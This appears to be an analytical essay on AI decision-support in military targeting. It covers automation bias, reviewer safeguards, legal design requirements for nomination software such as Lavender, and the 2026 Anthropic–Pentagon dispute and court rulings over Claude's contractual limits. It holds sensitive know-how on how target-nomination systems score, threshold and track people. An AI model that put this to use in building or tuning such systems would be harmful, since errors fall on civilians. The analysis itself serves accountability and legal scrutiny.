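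Experience gives reviewers only partial protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion*, a medical review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, even though the very experienced group had all the evidence in front of them and the skill to read it.

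### Two failures in air defence

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system misclassified two friendly aircraft, leading to attacks that killed three people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown's CSET, attributes the Army's mistakes partly to how it ran the system. Official guidance made automatic engagement the default, and training emphasised drills over judgement. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the Patriot was not in automatic mode, and a human confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. The Army had taught its crews to react fast and trust the system, so human approval added little protection against its errors.

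The USS Vincennes is the usual example of the opposite failure. On 3 July 1988 the ship, a US cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports only part of that account. Aegis recorded the aircraft's height and course accurately, but it was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", so the crew had to do that themselves.

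A sailor picked up a single transponder signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, which may have come from a military plane on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. He labelled the airliner an F-14, and the label stayed although the signal never came back. As the aircraft approached, another sailor reported that it was descending towards the ship, and by the end he was reportedly yelling, but the data on his display showed it climbing. The officer who advised the captain had the same data on his console but passed on the report without checking. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his crewmates.

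The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it would have settled the matter, because the aircraft was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings.

Medical specialists who assisted the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening rejects or misreads data that does not fit. If they were right, the crew overrode accurate data without ever deciding to distrust the machine, so "algorithm aversion" describes the error poorly. A reviewer who opens a folder labelled "militant" can make the same mistake, such as reading an ordinary trip to a supplier as a courier's journey.

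Crowe also saw a design problem in the large screen that the captain and his senior officers watched, which could not show height. He recommended looking into a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The equivalent for a nomination would be a folder that opens with the fact most likely to change the decision, such as the man's job or the date of the last evidence against him.

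### Judging before seeing the score

One way to keep the score from shaping a reviewer's judgement is to show it only after the reviewer has recorded that judgement. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick reaction and makes a person think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), on a task about replacing ingredients in meals. The forcing functions reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations of its advice did. But participants tended to prefer the less effective designs, and the benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

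Agudo and colleagues tested whether people judge a case more accurately before seeing an AI assessment than after. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with an AI assessment that was wrong in the third case. Of those who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

Most of the gain disappeared once the first group saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it. Only 43.2% of them then gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same stage, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment with 260 people, the figures were 31.3% and 29.5%. Only 25 of the 150 people in the first experiment simply accepted the wrong assessment, but another 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. A reviewer who moves from "civilian" to "unsure"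 has stopped objecting to the nomination without endorsing it.

The reviewer's first judgement therefore has to affect the decision even after they see the score. Agudo and colleagues suggest sending disagreements between human and machine to another person or a committee. Stewart and Kukucka recommend documenting every change of mind and having a second reviewer check the case without knowing the first one's decision. If two reviewers each catch half of the wrong names and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 75%, which raises precision from 90% to 97%. They will catch fewer if both see the same misleading folder.

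Hiding the score from reviewers is also difficult. If the queue contains only people who scored above the threshold, the reviewer can infer that the software considers each of them a likely fighter. To hide that, the force would have to mix in folders of people the software did not nominate.

### Showing the evidence against a nomination

Reviewers could also see the evidence against each nomination. For the phone repairer, the evidence might be that he runs a repair shop and that people in his trade often change handsets. Someone would have to look for such facts deliberately, because software that searches for signs of membership is not designed to collect them.

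The experimental support is limited. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research as showing that people rely less on wrong advice, but become more frustrated, when they have to consider why it might be wrong. That research appears to be *To Trust or to Think*, whose participants had to make their own decision before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. None of these steps gave them evidence against the advice.

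Stewart and Kukucka's experiment suggests that even conclusive contrary evidence can fail to prevent a mistaken identification. One of the three men had supposedly been in prison during the crime, so he could not have committed it. He still received 26.2% of the mistaken identifications, slightly more than the 22.6% for a man who had served in the military. The researchers suspect that participants noticed the word "incarcerated" and missed the dates. A folder should therefore spell out what a fact implies: "He was in hospital on the day of the attack, so he cannot have been the driver."

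### Planting known mistakes

A force can measure d by adding people it knows are not valid targets to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. Stewart and Kukucka recommend a similar method for face recognition, for example adding people who had died before the crime. They did not test whether it makes reviewers more accurate, but it makes sense as a way to measure them.

The measurement needs enough planted names to be precise. If reviewers catch 5 of 10, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 24% to 76%. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. The planted names must also be hard cases, such as real repairers, journalists and fighters' relatives who investigators have established are civilians. Random civilians with no suspicious contacts would be easy to reject and make the reviewers look better than they are.

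Planting wrong names also makes mistakes more common in the queue. If 10 of 100 names are wrong and the force adds 10 more, 18% of the queue is wrong. That alone may not keep reviewers alert, since the radiologists did badly even though 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Reviewers should also learn which planted names they missed, because experience improves accuracy only when people find out whether they were right.

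Planted folders are dangerous because each is a false nomination of a real or fictional civilian, and a unit could act on one that left the review system. The force would have to block these folders from reaching any strike list, even if every reviewer approved them.

### Minimum review times

A minimum review time prevents a 20-second approval, but it doesn't ensure that the reviewer uses the time well. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time and still deferred to random advice. Stewart and Kukucka also set no time limit. Extra time helps when the reviewer can use it to learn something new, for example by calling a colleague who knows the neighbourhood, listening to who now answers the phone, or requesting another day of surveillance. A rule that required one new source of evidence for each name would be harder to satisfy just by waiting.

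A minimum review time also limits how many people a force can nominate for attack. Twenty reviewers working ten-hour days and spending an hour on each name can handle 200 names a day. If the software produces 1,000, the commander has to find 80 more reviewers, leave names waiting, or raise the software's threshold for naming someone. With a higher threshold, the rule could improve precision even if the reviewers caught no more mistakes. But a commander under pressure for more targets would have a strong incentive to shorten the reviews instead.

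## Writing legal and ethical intent into the system

A reviewer sees a name only after other people have decided what counts as a target, which records to search and how high a score must be. Wolf (2025) argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target covers those earlier decisions too. Wolf divides the process into stages. Officials decide which class of people the force may attack, then choose a method and a set of features for recognising members of that class. Software and operators apply them, and the force identifies and locates each person. Careful work at one stage does not make up for carelessness at another. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because planners had mistaken it for a different building, not because anyone had classed an embassy as a lawful target.

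### Similarity as a stand-in for liability

In one of Wolf's examples, a force decides that certain people are lawful targets because they carry ammunition for an armed group. Carrying ammunition is then a "legally determinative" feature, meaning that it makes them liable to attack. A "proxy" feature only tends to accompany a legally determinative one. A uniform is usually an excellent proxy. The law allows an attack on a soldier because he belongs to the enemy's forces, whatever he is wearing, but in a war between regular armies almost everyone in the enemy's uniform does belong to them. Armed groups that hide among civilians offer no such sign, so software combines many weaker ones. Its operators want to find people who are liable to attack, but the software measures how closely people resemble those already on a list.

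Making the software more accurate at finding similar people does not close this gap, and can widen it. Suppose an armed group governs a territory and has 6,000 fighters and 4,000 civilian employees. An agency trains software to find people affiliated with the group, then improves it:

| | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters nominated | 4,000 | 5,900 |
| Civilian employees nominated | 500 | 3,900 |
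| Unconnected people nominated | 500 | 200 |
| Share of nominated people who are affiliated | 90% | 98% |
| Share of affiliated people whom the software finds | 45% | 98% |
| Share of nominated people who are lawful targets | 80% | 59% |

The improved version scores much better on both of the agency's own measures, but it nominates 4,100 civilians instead of 1,000. The first version missed most of the clerks because it was poor at detecting affiliation, and the improvement removed that accidental protection. Even if the system detected affiliation perfectly, only 60% of the people it nominated would be lawful targets.

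Picking only the highest scores may not help, because the people who most resemble known members include those whose work keeps them in touch with members, such as the journalist Ahmad Zaidan. Retraining can make things worse if the agency adds the 10,000 new names to its list of known members. 41% of the new examples will be civilians, so the next version will learn to flag civilians such as clerks.

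### Nine requirements

The requirements below draw on recent legal proposals and on the failures that officers and auditors have described:

1. The system defines a target in legal terms, not by affiliation.
2. Every training label meets that definition.
3. Scores are calibrated probabilities, and analysts check them for each subgroup.
4. An accountable authority sets the threshold, and demand for targets cannot move it.
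5. Analysts actively search for evidence that clears each person.
6. The software abstains when the data are thin or unfamiliar.
7. Nominations expire.
8. Nobody reuses a surveillance list as an attack list.
9. A removal from one list carries through to every copy.

### Definitions and labels

The first requirement addresses the loose use of "Hamas operative" that one of Lavender's developers reportedly complained about. A database with a single field for "member" makes this mistake easy. Developers could replace it with separate fields for the person's function, the acts that show it, the dates of those acts, and the legal test they satisfy. Each nomination would then need a specific claim, such as "he makes bombs for the group's military wing", and evidence for it. If analysts had only chat groups and phone contacts to enter, the record would remain a lead for further investigation.

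In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025), an engineer and an international lawyer, recommend that developers identify the legal obligations while planning a system, before setting its technical requirements. Otherwise, they warn, developers may optimise the system for technical performance instead of legal compliance.

A good definition achieves little if the training examples don't meet it. The source who complained about civil defence workers told Abraham that the training data also covered employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. To prevent this, two trained analysts could independently apply the legal definition to each example and leave out anyone they disagreed about. They would need evidence other than the features the software uses. If an analyst labels a man a fighter because of his contacts, and the software learns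 that fighters have such contacts, a test against those labels shows only that the software has copied the analyst.

This would leave far fewer examples, perhaps hundreds instead of thousands, and software trained on fewer examples makes more random errors. Adding examples reduces those errors but doesn't correct a wrong definition.

### Probabilities

A score from 1 to 100 or a count of suspicious facts is not automatically calibrated, so a score of 90 may not mean a 90% chance of being a valid target. In Wolf's illustration, a person who shows all ten of a system's features has a 90% chance of being a target. Someone who shows nine might have an 80% or 75% chance, depending on which feature is missing, and a single contrary fact, such as being a woman, might cut the chance to 0.1%.

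Analysts can calibrate a system by taking people whose status investigators have established, grouping them by score, and replacing each score with the share of that group who were valid targets. They also have to do this within subgroups, because a probability can be accurate overall but wrong for some of them. Suppose a system gives 1,000 people a 90% probability of being fighters, and 900 of them are. The 1,000 could consist of 800 people of whom 95% are fighters and 200 public employees of whom only 70% are, so the system would overstate the probability for public employees by 20 percentage points.

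Wolf describes how such a gap can arise. If most of the fighters in the training data belong to one ethnic group and most of the civilians to another, the software may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign that someone is a fighter. It will then make more mistakes in places where the civilians also belong to the first group.

Subgroups are often too small to measure well. If investigators check 20 public employees and find that 18 are fighters, the true share could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. A cautious system would assume 70% until it had more cases.

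### A threshold that demand cannot move

Officers who used Lavender said they attacked people with lower scores on days without enough targets. Developers can make it difficult to lower the threshold for this reason. They could design the software to run only if a named commander and a legal adviser had digitally signed the threshold. To change it, both would have to sign again and record a reason other than a shortage of targets.

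Some reasons for moving a threshold are legitimate. In Wolf's reading of the law, a commander deciding which precautions are feasible may weigh the military disadvantage of missing fighters against the civilians a precaution would save. A shortage of targets affects neither consideration, so it would not justify moving the threshold under this reading.

The threshold should also be a probability instead of a rank. An order for the top 100 names each day lets the standard fall over time, because once the force has targeted the obvious fighters, the hundredth name is less and less likely to be a fighter.

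Fixing the threshold is not enough if officers can change the definition of a target. The officer called B. told Abraham that the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the software then flagged police officers and civil defence workers. "They help the Hamas government, but they don't really endanger soldiers," he said. A broader definition produces more names at the same threshold, so it needs the same signatures as a change to the threshold.

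Law could require this kind of control. The US House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said the extension would be a "big change".

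### Evidence that clears a person

Software that learns only from known members cannot learn what an innocent explanation looks like. The Israeli military had this problem in the May 2021 Gaza war, according to *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), a review by the Washington think tank JINSA. JINSA reported that the military lacked data for training its algorithms on what is not a target, because nobody had kept records of the candidates that analysts examined and rejected. JINSA had little reason to invent this weakness, since it also credited the military's AI with finding more targets, faster and more precisely.

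JINSA's examples of targets were command posts and rocket launchers, but the same gap would matter at least as much when the targets are people. A rejected candidate is a person who looked like a target until somebody checked, so these cases are especially useful for teaching software the difference. Suppose 300 fighters and 300 rescue workers have the same calling pattern. Software trained only on the labelled fighters may give all 600 a high score. If it is also trained on the labelled rescue workers, it should give everyone with that pattern a score of about 50%, which is correct because the calls can't distinguish the two groups.

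The first step is to store every rejection with its reason, such as "he repairs phones" or "he bought this handset in March". Before anyone approves a name, analysts can also look for such reasons in business registers, hospital staff lists and records of phone sales. The software could hold each folder back until an analyst records where they looked and what they found. RUSI suggests that machine learning could help analysts combine reports into a rigorous picture of a single candidate, which would help with this search.

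Suppose a list of 1,000 names is 90% right. The search finds a civilian explanation for 40 of the 100 civilians and, misleadingly, for 18 of the 900 fighters. Each of those 58 people has only a 31% chance of being a fighter, and setting them aside raises the precision of the remaining list to about 94%. Finding no explanation is much weaker evidence. It raises the probability that a person is a fighter by less than four percentage points, so the system should not treat a displaced man as much more likely to be a fighter because he has no papers.

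In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker after he had loaded water jugs into his car. It also killed nine other civilians, seven of them children, according to Just Security. Finding out where he worked might have cleared him, whereas watching him load more jugs would not have.

The objection to such searches is that they take time. Wolf's test of feasibility weighs that time against the civilians saved, and he notes that halving the errors is worth more when 20 in 100 names are wrong than when one in 100 is. Halving them is also worth more when the list is longer.

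### Thin, unfamiliar and old data

A system that scores everyone will score even a man with only three phone calls on record. It should be able to return no score instead. Developers could require a minimum amount of recent data, or train several models on different parts of the data and withhold a nomination when the models' scores differ widely.

War can change what a piece of data indicates about a person. Human Rights Watch reports that on 13 October 2023 the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, where more than a million people lived, to leave. Frequent changes of address reportedly counted as a sign of militancy. Suppose that before the war 50% of fighters and 5% of civilians had recently moved. A move would then multiply the odds that someone was a fighter by ten, raising a 5% probability to about 34%. If 95% of fighters and 90% of civilians moved after the order, the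 correct multiplier would be less than 1.1. Software trained on the earlier data would still multiply the odds by ten, for hundreds of thousands of people at once. A program that compares incoming records with the training data could detect the change and suspend nominations until analysts had recalibrated the system.

When the system abstains, it protects people only if no nomination follows. If officers treat "unknown" as a reason to apply a weaker check, the people they know least about will get the least protection. However, a fighter who stays off the phone may never generate enough data to be nominated, and the force would have to find him some other way.

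Evidence also becomes less reliable with age. Suppose 2% of a group's members leave or stop fighting each month. If a man was 95% likely to be a fighter and no new evidence arrives, that probability falls below 90% in less than three months and to about 75% after a year. His nomination should lapse when the probability drops below the threshold, and rerunning the software on the same records should not renew it.

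Different facts need different expiry dates. Evidence of a man's role may stay valid for months, but evidence linking him to a phone may stay valid for only days. "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time," one source told Abraham. A location may be out of date within minutes. An approval from last month cannot satisfy the duty to verify as Sari (2026) describes it. Writing about autonomous weapons, Sari argues that the duty applies to the actual person selected for attack and continues until the force has identified him.

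### Reuse and removal

One of Abraham's sources described how names entered the software that tracked people to their homes: "you copy-paste from the lists that the target system produces." Analysts could just as easily copy names from a surveillance list, where a 25% chance of being a fighter may be enough to include someone. To prevent this, each record could carry a tag showing its purpose and the standard it met, and the attack system could reject names tagged for surveillance and block bulk imports. Analysts could still use the evidence behind a surveillance entry, such as an intercepted message, but they would have to open a new nomination and show that the evidence met the stricter standard for attack.

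The purpose of software can also change, which Assaad and Dorsey call "intention creep". Their example is Project Maven, which operators turned from video analysis to targeting by experimenting with it. They argue that such a change calls for a new legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare. But they think Lavender and the Gospel could in principle pass such a review, because the difficulty lies less in their design than in how the military used them. A useful review would therefore have to cover the number of names, the time allowed for checking each, and the action that follows.

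Removals from a target list fail when a correction reaches one database but not the others, as happened with the 2019 note about the Minab school. Agencies could keep one master record for each person and have every other system check the person's status there, including just before a strike. Units that lose their connection would need a local copy, which could expire after a few hours unless renewed.

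Removing someone should also change other people's scores. If the phone repairer's score rose because he shared a chat group with a supposed fighter whom analysts later cleared, the software has to recalculate it without that link. The agency should keep its reason for clearing a man and show it to anyone who opens his record. If it deleted everything about him, the software might nominate him again the following month, because his calls would still fit the pattern.

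### Four people

A civil defence worker digs survivors out of bombed buildings and often calls police officers and officials, some of whom have ties to fighters. Under the first requirement, the system should never nominate him, because rescue work is not a combat function and Additional Protocol I gives civil defence workers special protection. Software can settle the ordinary case by matching him to a staff list. If an informant says that he moves rockets at night, a person has to decide whether the informant is reliable and whether moving them amounts to taking a direct part in hostilities. If the agency distrusts the staff list because the armed group's own government compiled it, that is a reason to check his job in other ways, but not evidence that he is a fighter.

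If a man left the group 18 months ago, the software can report that its last evidence of a combat role is 18 months old and let the nomination lapse. It cannot determine whether he has left or has become more careful, since either would explain the lack of newer evidence. Before the system runs, lawyers and commanders have to choose between the ICRC's test, which is based on his present function, and the US manual's, under which he is expected to have made his departure clear. One of the officers Abraham interviewed said that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform "in the past year or two" could be bombed. If 2% of members leave each month, about 62% of the people who wore one two years ago are still members. Under the presumption of civilian status, the force could keep watching this man, but it should not nominate him for attack without newer evidence.

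**A relative using a fighter's old phone** is the case where software can help most. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes were of this kind. When a phone changes hands, its calling hours, contacts and overnight location often change too, and the new user's voice may not match earlier recordings. Software can detect these changes, unlink the phone from the fighter, and attach the old evidence to the fighter alone. Wolf points out that ordinary targeting usually requires a force either to classify a person, as when soldiers see an enemy uniform, or to identify a particular individual it has already approved as a target. A system that classifies people from data and finds them later has to do both, so it needs a separate check on who is holding the phone. Judgement is still needed when two brothers share the phone, because the software may not be able to separate their calls.

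**A fighter at home on leave** meets every requirement. His role is recent and well documented, nobody has found an innocent explanation, and a camera has confirmed his face. Under both the ICRC's test and the US manual, he is a lawful target even while asleep. The nomination is correct, but an attack on him at home could still be unlawful because of the other people in the house.

Software can estimate how many people are near a target, but poor data can make the estimate worthless. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake. The data seemed to come from systems for monitoring evacuation and projecting civilian harm, and its population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Even with a perfect count, a commander would still have to decide whether killing the target now was worth the expected bystander deaths, and whether the force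 could capture him or wait. Wolf observes that attacking suspects at home would seem to maximise harm to bystanders. To reduce that harm, tracking software that alerts an officer when a suspect arrives home could instead send the alert when he leaves.

### Whether legal judgement can be specified in advance

Many lawyers would object that distinction and proportionality depend on judgements nobody can write down beforehand. Whether a man with a crate is taking part in hostilities depends on what is in it, where he is taking it and what will happen there. Whether civilian deaths would be excessive depends on what the attack would achieve that day, and there is no common unit for comparing the two. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that relying too much on computational models can displace the contextual, qualitative judgement that proportionality requires,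 and may make civilian harm seem normal. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) also argues that AI is "mechanising" the law of targeting, including its less determinate parts.

A specified rule of proportionality might look like the fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths that officers described in Gaza. Abraham's sources said the allowance saved time because nobody had to weigh each strike. The Israeli military denies that it worked this way.

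The objection seems right about proportionality. Assaad and Dorsey, who want law built into systems wherever possible, write that safeguards for proportionality are rarely part of a system's architecture and arguably can't technically be added. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) treats proportionality as a principle for designing software, but says that applying it will usually involve human control.

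Some engineers have doubts about distinction for a different reason. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026), which concerns defences against drones, argues that requiring a machine-learning application to prove it can tell civilian from military objects may hinder innovation, and that developers need not face this requirement without any context. That is reasonable for a component that detects a drone's radio signal, because someone can work out later whose drone it is. The argument is weak for nomination software, because the purpose of that software is to suggest whether a person is civilian or military.

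A system can narrow the field and flag problems without deciding who is liable to attack, and this is the best reply to the lawyers. Although nobody can list every condition under which killing someone is lawful, it is possible to list many under which a nomination should not go ahead, such as when the only evidence is a list of contacts, the newest item is a year old, or nobody knows who now has the phone. Software can check for all of these and block a nomination without having the power to approve one. If it blocks a name wrongly, the force loses time and perhaps an opportunity, but officers can investigate and try again. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) takes a related approach to language models, basing benchmarks of their targeting choices on written rules such as the ban on attacks without a specific military objective.

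Defenders of existing systems give a similar reply. An article in JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, says that the Israeli military uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, and that analysts and legal advisers check the facts and the law afterwards. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the assumption that such tools merely assist. They draw on reports from Gaza to argue that the tools increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* likewise says that the systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

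Both criticisms are strong against software that searches a whole population. In the earlier example of a town of 1,000, the software gave officers folders on 65 people, 49 of whom came under suspicion only because it picked them out. Calling this "narrowing" hides that the software put them at risk. The criticisms are much weaker against software that checks candidates analysts found through other evidence, since it can only remove names.

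Supporters of population searches would answer that analysts didn't know who the junior fighters were, so they would have had few candidates to check. A force could still use the search to decide whom to watch, if the surveillance was lawful. But it should leave the score out of any later case for an attack and base that case on what the surveillance showed the person doing.

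## Whose intent counts when commanders, law and suppliers disagree

The nine requirements assume that whoever runs the system wants it to follow the law. A rule that blocks nominations based only on contacts does little good if a commander can order staff to switch it off. Several parties have some claim to decide what the system should do, and they may want different things.

### Five parties and one name

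Suppose the phone repairer's folder reaches a force with an impatient commander:

| Party | Position on the repairer |
|---|---|
| Analyst | Keep watching him, because some of his customers may be fighters |
| Commander | Kill him, because his repairs keep the armed group talking |
| State, through its rules of engagement | Attack only members of the armed wing whom two independent sources have identified |
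| Law of armed conflict | He is a civilian, because repairing phones is not direct participation in hostilities |
| Company that supplies the language model | No weapon may fire without a human decision; the contract has no rule about who the target is |

The law sets the outer limit. A state can impose stricter rules, as the US did when it required near certainty before strikes in Somalia, but it cannot authorise attacks that the law forbids. A commander can likewise be stricter than the rules of engagement but not looser. The hard cases are those in which the person using the software approves something that another party rejects.

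AI researchers often call a system aligned if it does what its user intends. A nomination system can do this and still lead to unlawful attacks. Suppose a commander asks for everyone who keeps an armed group's phones working, and the system correctly identifies four fighters who run the group's communications and 26 civilians who repair phones or sell SIM cards. The system has done what the commander intended, but the 26 civilians are not lawful targets.

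### Obeying the chain of command

One answer is that software should obey authorised officers, while the law binds the officers. Governments answer to voters, and courts can punish an officer for a war crime, including with prison, but not a program. A commander may also know things the database does not contain. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court against the AI company Anthropic, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of its product.

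Armies have relied partly on people refusing unlawful orders. Soldiers have a duty to disobey orders that are clearly unlawful, but software that replaces staff leaves fewer people who might do so. If each person working on an unlawful campaign has an independent 1% chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20.

When a contract allows all lawful uses, someone has to judge what is lawful. The military's own lawyers usually do this, and Hegseth has put their offices under review. A court may disagree with them years after a strike.

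### Building in legal limits

A second approach is to have the software block a nomination that breaks a written rule, or send it to someone outside the commander's unit. The software would also record each attempt to bypass the rule. The state would write the rules, so this need not give a company power over military operations.

Critics can reply that if the software blocks every nomination of a person on a hospital's staff list, armed groups will learn this and have a reason to put their fighters on the list. That is a good argument against an absolute block, but a weaker one against sending the case to a lawyer, who can ask whether the person has ever worked at the hospital.

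A more serious weakness is that the state may be the permissive party. If a government decides that rescue workers are militants, its software will apply that decision as reliably as it would a lawful one.

### Limits set by suppliers

A supplier does not take orders from the commander, so it might keep a limit that the state has abandoned. It also knows how its product fails. It can set limits by contract, which forbids a use but does not physically prevent it, or by training the model to decline certain requests.

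The objection to letting suppliers set limits is that nobody elected them. A supplier's staff may misunderstand the law or an operation they cannot see, and another company may set different limits. A company's right to refuse a sale is easier to defend than a power to interrupt an operation after the sale. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon) was largely about whether Anthropic's limits amounted to such a power.

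### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The company's military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, with both limits in place.

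That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered staff to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

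The operation to capture Nicolás Maduro worsened the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the capture. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about an operation raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. No one disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to the use of its technology in capturing Maduro.

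Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

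Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), it won a preliminary victory over one designation in California on 26 March. It lost in Washington on 8 April, when the federal appeals court declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.

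### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law at issue concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process.

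Much of her reasoning concerned what Anthropic can do to Claude once the military has it. Michael had warned that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or see what the military asks it. The two limits were contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

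### The appeal ruling and the dissent

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law before it is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users.

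The majority held that a supplier needs no bad motive to count as a risk. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow something. On that reading, a company that openly trains a model to decline a task is manipulating the model to deny a function. CCIA, a technology industry group that backed Anthropic in court, considers the ruling a troubling precedent.

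The majority also answered the point that Anthropic cannot change the Claude that the Pentagon already has. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make an operation fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

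Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

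The two rulings are partly compatible because the laws differ, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagree about the government's motive. According to an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing Pentagon business, and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. That is good evidence that the refusal prompted the break, but weaker evidence that it explains the severity of the response. Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government dissatisfied with a model can simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

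The majority is right that whoever trains a model influences what it does, and a military that depends on one should worry about that. The same concern applies to every supplier that trains new versions. Anthropic differed in that it had stated limits it would not give up. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". But a buyer can plan around a limit it knows about, and treating disclosed limits as a security risk gives other companies a reason not to disclose theirs.

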